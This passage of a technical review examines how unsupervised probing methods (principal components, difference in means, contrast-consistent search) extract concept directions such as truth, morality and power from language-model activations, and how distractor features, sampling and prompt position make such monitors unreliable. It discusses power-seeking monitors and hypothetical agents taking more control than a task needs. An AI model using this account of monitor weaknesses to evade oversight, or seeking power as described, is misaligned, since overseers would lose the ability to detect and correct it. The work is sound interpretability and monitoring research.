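Later implementations treat the sign differently, and what they call principal-component analysis doesn't always compute the same vector. In *Aggregate and conquer*, a study of methods for detecting and steering concepts, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) multiply each positive-minus-negative difference by +1 or −1 at random. On average this gives mm′ + S, just as alternation does. The two methods are nearly equivalent with many pairs, but with five pairs there is a 1 in 16 chance that all the random signs agree and centring removes m entirely, which can't happen with strict alternation.

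Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) offer two variants in EasySteer, an open-source toolkit for steering. Their "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, which leaves half of the difference for one member and minus half for the other. Because every pair contributes both signs, the signs balance exactly for any number of pairs. In the two-axis example, the variances are 4.25 and 2.5, a quarter of 17 and 10, so the first principal component lies along the concept axis.

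The other variant, "Diff PCA", applies the analysis to positive-minus-negative differences in a fixed order. If the routine centres its input, as standard ones do, the variances are 1 and 10, and the first component follows the nuisance direction. Both variants then orient the vector by comparing the average projections of positive and negative texts. This step only chooses between the two ends of an axis, so it cannot correct a vector that lies along the wrong one. The two variants, despite their similar names, could therefore produce perpendicular vectors from the same data.

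Xu and colleagues also report that principal-component analysis sometimes did better than difference in means. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 50.6% to 62.7%, compared with 56.8% for difference in means. On a smaller Qwen model, difference in means did slightly better, with 60.1% against 59.2%. They give only one figure for principal-component analysis on each model and do not say which variant they used. These are steering results, but they count against any general rule that the leading component is the worse choice.

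*Two bugs in repeng*, by the developer bamdad, describes an extreme case of the same-order failure in *repeng*, a Python library for making steering vectors. Bamdad paired one fixed positive prompt, "Tell me about oceans.", with many different negative prompts. Every difference then contains the same positive activation, so centring removes it along with the average negative activation and leaves only the variation among the negative prompts. At every layer, the library's vector had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negative prompts alone, which means that the two lay along the same line. Vectors from separate halves of the data had similarities of only about 0.1 to 0.4 with each other, compared with about 0.98 for difference in means. The source is a blog post that covers only this arrangement of prompts, but the main result follows from the algebra.

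bamdad also found that the library gave different vectors on repeated runs with identical data, because it calculated the component with a randomised algorithm and no fixed starting seed. Strong concepts were stable enough to hide the problem. For weak or abstract ones, the similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90.

### Where labels enter an unsupervised procedure

Zou and colleagues describe their procedure as unsupervised by default. The fitting step works without labels, but information about which texts are positive enters the procedure before and after that step. In Floyed's version of the code, the function that finds the first component ignores labels, while the function for difference in means stops with an error if they are missing.

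Label information can enter when the researcher forms the pairs. In the example, pairing each positive text with a negative one raised the concept's variance from 9 to 17, enough to change which direction had the most variance. The researcher doesn't need to know which text in a pair is positive, because each difference can be given a random sign, but does need to know that the two texts are opposites. This knowledge came from the rankings for the power concept and from the opposed instructions for the two functions. The functions required no judgments from annotators, but the class of each activation was still known.

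Researchers need labels to choose the vector's sign. Without them, they would not know whether a high score meant more power-seeking or less. A monitor that reads the score directly needs the correct sign. Beaglehole and colleagues say the sign matters only for steering, which is true for their detectors because they train a further classifier on the scores, and that classifier can learn to reverse them.

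Choosing the better of two orientations also inflates a vector's accuracy on the texts used for the choice. A worthless vector puts the positive text higher in half of the pairs on average, but with five pairs, its better orientation will be right in at least three, and in 69% of pairs on average. Accuracy on a few training pairs is therefore weak evidence that a vector is useful.

The researcher also uses labels to choose the layer. In one TruthfulQA experiment, Zou and colleagues used 25 labelled science questions to choose both the sign and the layer. In another, they used the same six questions to fit the vector and choose its layer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the layer that performed best on the test itself reached 64.2% accuracy, 10 points higher than the layer chosen with the six questions. Their headline results use the layer chosen beforehand, not the one that performed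 best on the test, but the gap shows how much accuracy can depend on the layer, which the unsupervised step does not determine. For the concepts of probability, risk and monetary value, they extracted each vector from 50 pairs and used another 25 to select the layer.

This weakens the case for using principal-component analysis to avoid labels. For the power concept and both functions, the researchers already knew which member of each pair was positive, so they could have averaged the differences without further annotation. For the functions, this would not have required any human judgment of individual texts. The morality concept was the only case where they set aside labels that difference in means would have required. Its pairs were random, so the result depends on whatever varies most among the scenarios.

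## When the leading component follows a surface feature

Principal-component analysis returns the direction with the most variance, whatever that direction represents, so the leading component can follow a surface feature instead of the intended concept. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this risk in an appendix on question-answering. They extracted a direction for correct answers from LLaMA-2 models using between 3 and 25 examples, depending on the benchmark, and averaged the accuracy over ten random draws of examples. They attributed the occasional very poor draw to "superficial features" of the examples that the first component captured. They didn't name these features, but they expected that methods designed to remove them would raise accuracy further.

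On this account, the problem is bad luck with small samples. The TruthfulQA results fit that explanation, since accuracy varied less than half as much with two small sets of purpose-made questions as with random draws of science questions. But, as in the example with two axes, a larger sample can't help if a surface feature varies more than the concept across the whole dataset. This has happened in experiments on truth, which researchers have studied in this way for longer than morality or power. In some of them, the leading component did no better than chance at its intended task.

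### Truth as the leading component

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the leading component to look for truth. They wanted to learn what a model knows without relying on human labels, which may be wrong. They gave the model each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". The two versions differed by one word, and only one was true. They recorded the activation at the last token of each version and subtracted one from the other.

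Each difference then contains the effect of the word and the effect of truth. The word's effect is the same in every pair, because the order is always yes minus no. The effect of truth changes sign from question to question, because "yes" is the true answer about cats but "no" is the true answer to "Is 22 + 59 = 237?". Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and did the same for "no". This centring would remove the concept if every pair were ordered by the concept, but here it removes the unwanted effect of the word. The effect of truth remains because each answer is correct for half of the questions. They then took the first component of what remained, classified questions by whether they scored above or below zero, and used labels only to decide which side meant "yes".

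Across ten datasets and five models, this method was right 70.1% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a linear probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. These averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0 answered 90.5% of the questions correctly when asked, but the leading component of its activations reached only 65.3%. A model can therefore do a task very well even when the correct answer is not the most prominent feature of its activations.

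Burns and colleagues' main method was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to assign each version of a question a probability of being true. The training penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to one, and also if neither is close to zero. They argued that few features other than truth would meet both conditions. CCS scored 71.2%, only about a point more than the leading component, which doesn't use this logical structure. Burns and colleagues took the similar results as a sign that truth is often a prominent feature. That was a fair reading of their datasets, but nobody had added another prominent feature that could compete with truth.

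Zou and colleagues later reported a much larger advantage over CCS, 82% against 69% on six of the same datasets with the model DeBERTa. Principal-component analysis probably doesn't explain this gap, because Burns and colleagues had found the leading component slightly less accurate than CCS on DeBERTa, at 77.0% against 78.5%. It's more likely that the gap arose because Zou and colleagues also changed the prompts and read the activation at the word naming the concept.

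### Banana, Shed and Alice

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) deliberately added competing features to the data. They tested T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions called T5-FLAN-XXL, and the larger Chinchilla-70B, all now several generations old. They compared CCS, the leading component of the paired differences, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. A probe trained on labels served as a ceiling and a probe with random weights as a floor. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which mattered most for CCS because its result depends on its random starting weights.

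In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other. With these ordinary prompts, all three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Both versions of a review received the same word, which was unrelated to the review.

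Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%, while the leading component and k-means now identified the inserted word with high accuracy. CCS results varied with the random seed, and many of its probes identified the word perfectly. The model still represented the sentiment, since a plot of the first three components showed a faint grouping by sentiment alongside two clear groups by word.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation for why subtraction failed to remove a word that appears in both members of a pair. A model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves, so the activation for "positive" followed by "Banana" is not the sum of the two words' effects. Suppose that the difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions is D + b when the prompt ends in "Banana" and D − b when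 it ends in "Shed", and that the review's sentiment adds or subtracts t. Centring removes D and leaves ±b ± t. If b and t are at right angles, with lengths of 3 and 2, the variance is 9 along b and 4 along t. The first component then follows b and separates prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

The position of the inserted word may have made the effect larger. Farquhar and colleagues read the activation at the last token, which in the altered prompts belonged to the inserted word instead of the label.

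Their next experiment was less artificial. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and ended with "I think it is" and the label. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. This happened at every layer of Chinchilla that the researchers examined.

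Farquhar and colleagues point out that this direction may only track whether two words in the prompt, each either "positive" or "negative", match. This explanation fits the data as well as the idea that the direction represents what Alice believes, as it seems to, which would make it about stance rather than a surface feature.

The leading component didn't always follow the distractor. When Chinchilla had to classify texts by topic, the first component still followed the correct answer, and the inserted word appeared in the second. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the random words than the other models, and the prompt had to state Alice's opinion five times before the methods clearly followed it. In another experiment, worked examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla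 learned to predict her wrong answers, but the leading component stayed accurate. Even so, a plot of the activations showed four clusters, one for each combination of topic and opinion, so a somewhat different dataset might have reversed the result. The feature that the leading component followed depended on the model, the task and the strength of the distractor, and a researcher without labels could not tell which feature it was.

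### The theorem on contrast-consistent search

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that CCS cannot single out truth. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, some probe satisfies the CCS conditions perfectly while sorting the questions by that property.

A probe can get a perfect score without containing any information about which answers are true. Suppose its output depends only on whether a question mentions an animal. If the question mentions one, the probe outputs 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version. Otherwise, it does the reverse. The two outputs always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both penalties are zero. A further theorem extends this to imperfect probes by showing that, for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, another probe sorts them that way and has the same penalty. The proof uses Farquhar and colleagues' corrected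 version of the penalty, which treats high and low probabilities alike.

The researchers acknowledge that their theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express every one of them or that training would find them.

Neither theorem applies directly to principal components, because principal-component analysis doesn't use the CCS penalty. That penalty doesn't favor truth over the presence of an animal, as long as a probe can express both. Principal-component analysis ranks directions by variance, so a single direction normally comes first. If truth has the most variance, the leading component will always follow truth, and the theorems about CCS don't rule this out. The evidence against the leading component comes from the experiments, which applied principal-component analysis to the paired differences and found that the leading component followed the inserted words.

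There is nevertheless a mathematical connection. Let X and Y be the scores of the "yes" and "no" versions along some direction, after centring. Laurito and colleagues expand the variance of their difference as

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E stands for the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles the CCS demand for confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles the demand for consistency. Directions with high variance therefore tend to do well under CCS too. This fits a comparison in which Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. A failure of CCS is thus some evidence about the leading component, though the experiment with companies shows that one can fail without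 the other.

### Remedies and their limits

Burns et al. and Farquhar et al. already normalised each side of a pair. Normalisation removes only what is constant across all pairs, such as the difference between "yes" and "no". It did not remove the effect of the inserted words because that effect differed between the two halves of the data.

Cluster normalisation, which Laurito and colleagues proposed, deals with this case. The researcher first averages the two activations in each pair. Every pair has one true and one false version, so truth should cancel, while a word that occurs in both versions remains. An algorithm then groups the averages into clusters, without being told how many there are, and the researcher normalises each side of the pairs separately within each cluster. In the example above, the "Banana" pairs lose D + b and the "Shed" pairs lose D − b. Only ±t is left, so the first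 component follows the sentiment.

Laurito and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B and measured accuracy on the true sentiment.

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Leading component | 51% | 81% |
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | Leading component | 68% | 69% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |

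When the distractor was random words, the remedy closed most of the gap between the leading component and a labelled probe, which scored 94%. When it was Alice's opinion, a less artificial distractor, the leading component gained only one point, against a ceiling of 85%. Alice's opinion did less damage here than on Chinchilla, since the 68% in the table is well above chance. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues on the other models they tried, and they could not reproduce the experiment with companies on any of three models. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, although random words brought the leading component down to chance in both studies.

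Zou and colleagues recommend matching the pairs more closely, which removes anything that adds the same amount to both activations. But the pairs in these experiments differed by only one word, and it is hard to match two texts more closely than that. Unwanted features still may not cancel, because that word can interact with everything around it.

Researchers can also vary the prompt template, so that the leading component can't depend on one wording. Burns and colleagues used an average of nine templates per dataset and normalised the activations for each template separately. When Farquhar and colleagues compared one template with several, they found no major effect. A single template was slightly worse in some cases and slightly better in others. This is not surprising, because changing the template doesn't change the reviews and questions or any surface features they contain.

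The choice of template also matters because it affects the accuracy of unsupervised methods, and without labels there is no principled way to choose the better prompt. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues added an instruction to interpret each question literally and not to fall for common myths. This improved all the unsupervised methods on Chinchilla, with the largest gains for the leading component and k-means. Laurito and colleagues saw the same effect on a different set of true and false claims, where the leading component scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with the instruction. Cluster normalisation changed neither figure.

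### Salience tests from 2026

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tests distractors that are more realistic than the word "Banana" at the end of a text. The researchers, from the MATS training programme, the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, without chat training. They compared CCS and the leading component with several ways of prompting the model, and with a probe trained on labels for an easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger.

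One set of tests used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model saw a correct and an incorrect solution and had to judge whether the first was better. The researchers marked one solution, chosen at random, with an irrelevant feature. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had reached the same answer as that solution. In others, the solution had extra exclamation marks and question marks, or was written in the past or future tense. Mentioning the professor lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the change of tense.

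Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view was the most salient of the three features to the model. They inferred this from the loss of accuracy and did not measure salience independently, so the explanation is nearly circular. One could check it for the leading component by comparing how much variance each feature adds to the differences.

Their other tests used unaltered texts. LIAR is a dataset of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two sets of labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt concerned political leaning, every method's output matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When it concerned factual correctness, nearly every method's output still matched the leaning labels better, and the exceptions all combined many principal components. Something similar happened with Civil Comments, a dataset of readers'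 comments on news sites. Even when the prompt concerned sexual explicitness, the output of all but one method matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels.

These two tests are the closest to the 2023 concept templates, which also use an instruction to make the target prominent. The prompt "Consider the amount of power in the following scenario" may well increase the variation due to power, as a similar prompt apparently did for utility. But the results on LIAR show that naming the target is not always enough to make it more prominent than a stronger feature in the same texts.

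Farquhar and colleagues also found this problem in two methods that don't use principal components, prompting the model and training a probe on an easier task. Replacing the leading component with another method that lacks labels for the actual task therefore isn't a safe solution. Labels for the task itself seem to help, since a simple labelled probe worked well throughout their experiments.

Canavan and colleagues tried two further remedies. They combined the scores from 128 or 256 principal components, in case a later one followed the truth, weighting them by either agreement with the majority or accuracy on the easy labelled task. This helped with some distractors, as on LIAR, but not reliably. They also applied cluster normalisation to the problems with the professor's opinion and found no appreciable gain for CCS or the leading component, which agrees with the one-point gain for Alice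 in 2024.

The researchers also studied unbalanced training data. Burns and colleagues' method needs each answer to be correct about half the time, because otherwise centring removes some of the information about truth along with the information about wording. As expected, the leading component did much worse on GSM8K when every training solution was correct. But it did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was incorrect, and the researchers could not explain why. They also tested whether the methods could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random malicious sequence above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probe trained on the easy task reached 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75.

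In a final test, the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively right answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the politics, but the scores for the political claims were about as spread out as those for the mathematics. One of the CCS probes separated the examples mainly by the dataset they came from. The researchers concede that the mixture was artificial. However, a monitor for immorality would also be used on both clear wrongs and contested cases, and a strong score on a contested case might be very weak evidence of immorality.

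### Consequences for the morality and power vectors

This evidence concerns truth or other labels such as toxicity, and most of it comes from pairs that contain the same text with two different answers. The stimuli for morality and power are designed differently, which changes both the risk and the available remedies.

The morality concept is the most exposed to this problem. Its pairs combine two different scenarios at random, so surface features can survive subtraction without interacting with anything. If half of the scenarios ended in "Banana" and half in "Shed", half of the pairs would contain one of each, and the plain difference between the two words would enter the analysis. Normalising each side doesn't help, because neither side of a random pair has a fixed meaning. The main requirement of cluster normalisation is that the average of a pair contains no information about the target.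 Morality pairs don't meet it, because the average of two thefts is likely to differ from the average of two harmless errands.

Balance matters for these pairs too. If only 1% of the scenarios described wrong acts, about 2% of the random pairs would contrast a wrong act with an acceptable one, instead of half. In the earlier two-axis example, this would cut the concept's contribution to the variance from 8 to about 0.3, against 10 for the nuisance. For the same reason, the first component extracted from a well-behaved model's ordinary output would be very unlikely to represent immorality.

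For the power concept, one scenario in each pair ranks higher in power than the other. Normalising the higher-ranked and lower-ranked scenarios separately would remove the average difference in power, which the researcher wants to keep.

The function templates look more like the pairs of Burns and colleagues, since the same sentence appears after two opposed instructions. But the constant difference within each pair, which is a nuisance in the yes/no pairs, here contains the target along with the effect of the instruction's wording, such as "moral" against "immoral". Any normalisation that removed the effect of the wording would also remove the role. Features of the sentence should mostly cancel, but some can remain if they interact with the instruction, as "Banana" did with the label.

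Zou and colleagues report no distractor test of this kind for the morality or power vectors. In their experiment with misleading suggestions from the user, they extracted the vectors from clean prompts and added the suggestions only when scoring new prompts. The results therefore don't show which direction the method would have found if the stimuli had included the suggestions.

In the published results, the morality and power vectors both classified scenarios clearly better than chance, so neither followed a feature unrelated to the labels, as the leading component did with "Banana". Accuracy can't rule out that a vector follows a feature that accompanies the target in both the training and test scenarios, such as high rank in the case of power. To check for this, a researcher could assign the feature at random, as in the Alice experiment, for instance by randomly giving the narrator of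 each power scenario a grand or humble job title. If a vector extracted from the altered scenarios ranked them by title, part of the original vector's accuracy might come from rank. The test would need no new annotation because both datasets already have labels.

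## Whether one component can represent morality or power

Even a vector that avoids surface features may represent only part of a concept as broad as morality or power. Principal-component analysis finds a series of components. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. If power varies along several directions, the first component could capture one of them, a mixture of them, or the contrast between two.

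### What explained variance measures

A component's explained variance is its share of the total variance, and the list of shares in descending order is the spectrum. The spectrum measures how concentrated the variation is but doesn't identify what varies. In the earlier two-axis example, pairs in alternating order had variances of 17 along the concept axis and 10 along the nuisance axis, so the first component explained 63% of the variance. Pairs in the same order had variances of 1 along the concept axis and 10 along the nuisance axis after centring, so the first component explained 91%. That larger share could be mistaken for stronger evidence of a single concept, although the component follows sentence length.

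Zou and colleagues applied principal-component analysis to the raw activations of high-utility and low-utility scenarios, without labels, and plotted the variance explained by each of the first ten components. The first explained far more than the others, which they took as a sign that models learn to separate the two groups. They also found that the two groups followed separate paths along the top two components as the model read them, and that the first component classified test scenarios well. These results support their conclusion, but the plot alone does not, because scenarios that differed mainly in length could produce the same plot.

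They published no spectrum for morality or power, in their discussion of those concepts or in the appendices. The utility result is a poor guide to what they would have found, because utility is a single quantity for ranking scenarios, while their power dataset distinguishes ten kinds of power.

### A spectrum for moral texts

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives a spectrum for moral content in OLMo-3-7B, an open chat model. The paper compares moral and neutral texts from three datasets: Moral Stories (which describes everyday actions), Understanding Fables, and the Commonsense Morality task that Zou and colleagues had used. In one illustrative pair, a woman returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake in the moral text, and counts her change before leaving the shop in the neutral one.

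The pooled differences had singular values of 31, 18, 15 and 14, followed by a long, flat tail. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the first component had about three times the variance of the second (961 against 324). But explaining 90% of the variance took 385 of a possible 4,096 components, so a chart of only the first ten would make the first component look more dominant than it was.

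Reblitz-Richardson interprets 385 as the rank of the texts' content, meaning the number of independent directions it occupies, not the rank of morality. The two sentences about change differ in moral content, but also in whether someone made a mistake and whether anyone leaves a shop. Another pair differs in whether a cyclist has fallen. Each pair adds its own incidental directions, so a more varied set of texts would probably raise the count even if the moral part stayed the same. The 385-dimensional space also didn't help identify moral directions, because random directions had 0.7 to 0.8 of their length inside it, as did directions for refusal and for the speaker's persona. Uniformly random directions would have only about 0.31, so the paper's random directions were presumably drawn to match the variances of the activations, as in its other comparisons.

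Reblitz-Richardson therefore averaged the differences within each dataset, which cancels much of the incidental content and leaves one direction per dataset. The fables direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the pooled moral direction (an angle of 58 degrees), and the ETHICS direction had 0.36 (69 degrees). Reblitz-Richardson treats the space that the three directions span as the model's moral subspace. This space is three-dimensional because of the choice of three datasets, since any three directions that don't lie in one plane span three dimensions. Some of the angle may also come from genre, because a fable differs from a one-sentence confession in more than its moral content. Still, these angles are a reason not to treat a vector from ETHICS as the model's direction for morality in general.

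One direction may be enough within a single dataset. Moral Stories had one dominant direction, which explained 7.5% of the variance among the differences. That share is small, but if the remaining 92.5% were spread evenly over 400 directions, each would explain only about 0.2%. A leading component can therefore be easy to find even when most of the variance comes from incidental content.

Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much the leading components matter to the model's processing, using 42 pairs of matched requests that led to opposite moral judgments. The experiment copied activations from one request's run into the other's. Copying only the top components of the moral differences showed how much of the full effect those components accounted for.

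| Components copied | Share of effect on moral judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

The component that explained the most variance had almost no effect on judgment or refusal. A single direction for harm accounted for 33% of the effect on refusal, so one direction can have a substantial effect without explaining the most variance. The experiment covers one model and measures internal scores for judgment and refusal, not the model's written answers.

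The spectrum also depends on the position of the activation. Reblitz-Richardson summarised spectra by the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ is the variance of each component. The ratio equals the number of components if all have the same variance, and falls towards one if a single component dominates. In four open models, it was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the formatting token where the prompt ends and the model's reply begins, but above 33 across the text itself in the three models with a reported figure. The 2023 prompts for the morality and power concepts end at about the same point, where variation is confined to fewer directions whatever the scenarios are about.

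A few activation entries with very large values can also produce a dominant first component. In a companion methods note, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson found that some raw activations from Qwen and Llama models varied along little more than one dimension, and that rescaling every entry to the same variance removed this near-collapse. This is a further reason for caution about the utility spectrum, which came from raw activations.

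### Whether the differences point the same way

A more direct test for a shared direction is the cosine between each positive-minus-negative difference and the difference in means. Unlike a spectrum, this cosine isn't raised by a feature that varies widely but has the same average in the positive and negative examples.

The result still depends on noise. If the shared difference has length |m| and the noise has total variance T, a typical cosine is about |m|/√(|m|² + T). In the two-axis example this is 4/√(16 + 11), or 0.77. Adding 1,000 more axes with a noise variance of 1 each would lower it to 0.12 without changing the shared difference. Small samples can raise the cosine even when the pairs have nothing in common. If n differences have equal length and are at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 1/√n with their average. That is 0.45 for 5 pairs and 0.09 for 128, the usual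 range in the 2023 work. The test is therefore more reliable on pairs left out of the average.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used agreement to explain why steering works for some behaviours and not others. They took 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes and computed a difference-in-means vector for each set at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. They then steered the model with each vector and measured whether it favoured the target answer more. Sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which the model shifted away from the target answer. Such shifts occurred on about a third of the questions overall, and on 3% to 50% of the questions in individual sets.

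Low agreement has at least two possible causes. The model may not represent the behaviour along one direction, or the examples may fail to bring out a direction that exists. Braun (2026) favours the first explanation in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer treatment of the same experiments, and argues that a single added vector is too simple for behaviours that models often represent non-linearly. Agreement scores alone can't distinguish the two causes, but testing several sets of examples for the same behaviour would help.

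Braun and colleagues also built vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats. Pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors steered about equally well on average. The researchers attribute some of the difference in direction to position, since some formats take the activation at the answer and others just before it. A vector's success at steering is therefore weak evidence that it is the only direction for a behaviour, or even that it is close to other successful ones. For the same format, repeated samples of 5 to 30 examples also gave widely different vectors, while samples of 200 to 500 gave nearly identical ones.

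Braun and colleagues tested only one model, but later work found the same pattern in newer ones. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets on persona, truthfulness and safety. Agreement correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. The signal-to-noise ratio R, which is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes, correlated slightly more strongly overall, at 0.69 to 0.82. The two measures are closely related, since the formula above makes the square of the agreement roughly R/(1 + R) when positive and negative examples are matched at random.

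The intrinsic dimension of the differences, an estimate of how many dimensions they occupy, correlated with steerability at only 0.16 to 0.39. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation of the 385 components, because differences can spread over many incidental dimensions and still share a useful direction.

To find out what their measures detect, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known target direction and many overlapping noise directions. Both measures correlated with how closely the difference in means matched the target, with rank correlations of 0.90 for agreement and 0.91 for the signal-to-noise ratio. In real stimuli, a surface feature such as rank may accompany power, but the artificial noise had the same distribution in positive and negative examples, so the test did not cover that case.

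Of the 38 datasets, one covers discomfort with power and another covers whether the ends justify the means, but Bhattarai and Alhanai report correlations for groups of datasets and not for either of these separately. Zou and colleagues did not publish agreement scores for morality or power. Calculating them for morality would require the ETHICS labels, which difference in means would also require.

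### Ten kinds of power, one figure

Zou and colleagues published a single accuracy for power, 72.5%, without explaining how it relates to their scans for the ten kinds. If it is an average, it could hide large differences between the kinds. Five vectors with 90% accuracy and five with 55% would also average 72.5%. If it comes from one vector for all ten kinds, that vector may not fit any of them well.

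Suppose that activations have one axis for the amount of power and another for menace, and that half of the pairs concern coercive power and half expert power. Powerful coercers are more menacing than powerless people, while experts are less menacing than laypeople. The table gives two noise-free versions of this example, both with the two kinds of pairs alternating. Each difference is the high-power activation minus the low-power one, with the power coordinate listed first and menace second.

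| | Power difference larger | Menace difference larger |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive pairs | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Expert pairs | (3, −2) | (2, −3) |
| Cosine between the two kinds | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| Variance along power and menace | 9 and 4 | 4 and 9 |
| First component | Power | Menace |
| Pairs ranked correctly | All | All of one kind, none of the other |

In both versions, the first component explains 69% of the variance and the second explains 31%. In the first version, the leading component measures what the two kinds share, although it lies 34 degrees from the direction of each. In the second version, it measures the contrast between them. Difference in means would find the power axis in both versions because the menace differences cancel.

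That cancellation depends on equal numbers of each kind of pair. If 80% of the pairs in the second version were coercive, the first component would lie about 6 degrees from the coercive direction. With its sign chosen to fit the majority, it would rank every coercive pair correctly and every expert pair incorrectly, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Difference in means would make the same errors. Separate scans only partly avoid this problem, because the kinds overlap.

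Comparing the ten vectors with one another would show how much they share. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) made a similar comparison for six areas of morality: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It used linear probes to find a direction for each area in small OLMo models without chat training. Cosines near 1 would have meant one general moral direction, and cosines near 0 six unrelated ones. The average was between 0.22 and 0.27, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the six directions had something in common but were largely distinct. Reblitz-Richardson could not rule out that the common part was emotional force instead of morality. Each probe also had only 64 training texts in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and noise from such small samples tends to lower the cosines.

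If the ten kinds of power had an average pairwise cosine of 0.25, their average direction would have a cosine of √((1 + 9 × 0.25)/10), or about 0.57, with a typical kind. A single power vector would then lie about 55 degrees from that kind's own direction and capture about a third of its squared length. Scenarios that combine several kinds could be even harder to represent. In the same study, probes for dilemmas between two moral areas, such as care against authority, found directions that the separate directions for those areas only partly explained.

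The comparison would also depend on where in the text the researcher took the activations. At the formatting token before OLMo-3's reply, about one in twenty pairs of unrelated directions had a cosine above 0.41, because the activations there vary along few dimensions. A cosine of 0.25 between two power vectors at that token would therefore be little evidence that they are related, and the 2023 power prompt has its activations read at roughly that position. The study of six moral areas avoided this position by averaging activations over the whole text.

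## Described power, assigned role or the model's own stance

Even if a direction represents power well, and not some surface feature, a monitor that uses it could give a model's writing a high score for several reasons, only some of which would worry a developer. The model may be summarising a coup, playing a tyrant at a user's request, or about to give itself more control than its task requires.

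### Five readings of a high score

If a monitor's score rises when an agent that manages a company's accounts writes "I will take control of the payment system", the rise may reflect only the wording. "Take control" is common in texts about power, and a vector that tracked such phrases would also respond to a sentence about a parent taking control of the television.

The score may instead reflect that the sentence describes someone gaining power. It would then be just as high if the agent had copied the sentence from a novel.

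The reading may also reflect the model's judgement of the text, for instance that taking over the payment system is unacceptable. A developer can learn something about the model from that judgement, since another model could judge the same sentence differently. But a model can recognise a seizure of power without having any tendency to carry one out.

An assigned role is another possible cause. If the user has told the agent to play a ruthless executive, its activations may represent that character's ambition while it plays the role. Or the model itself may be inclined to seek power, meaning that it tends to acquire control when it can, across many tasks, even when no one has assigned it such a role. Stance, as defined earlier, covers both judgement and inclination, but a monitor for power-seeking needs to detect the inclination.

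A contrast between two prompts can isolate only what differs between them. The table shows what differs in the 2023 templates.

| Possible cause of the score | Concept templates | Function templates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Differ between the scenarios | Same in the scenario, different in the instruction |
| Description | Differs, as intended | Same in the scenario, but the instruction describes an ambitious or immoral person |
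| Judgement | Differs, and the prompt invites it | May differ, because an act can suit one character and not the other |
| Assigned role | No role | Differs, as intended |
| Inclination without a role | Not varied | Not varied |

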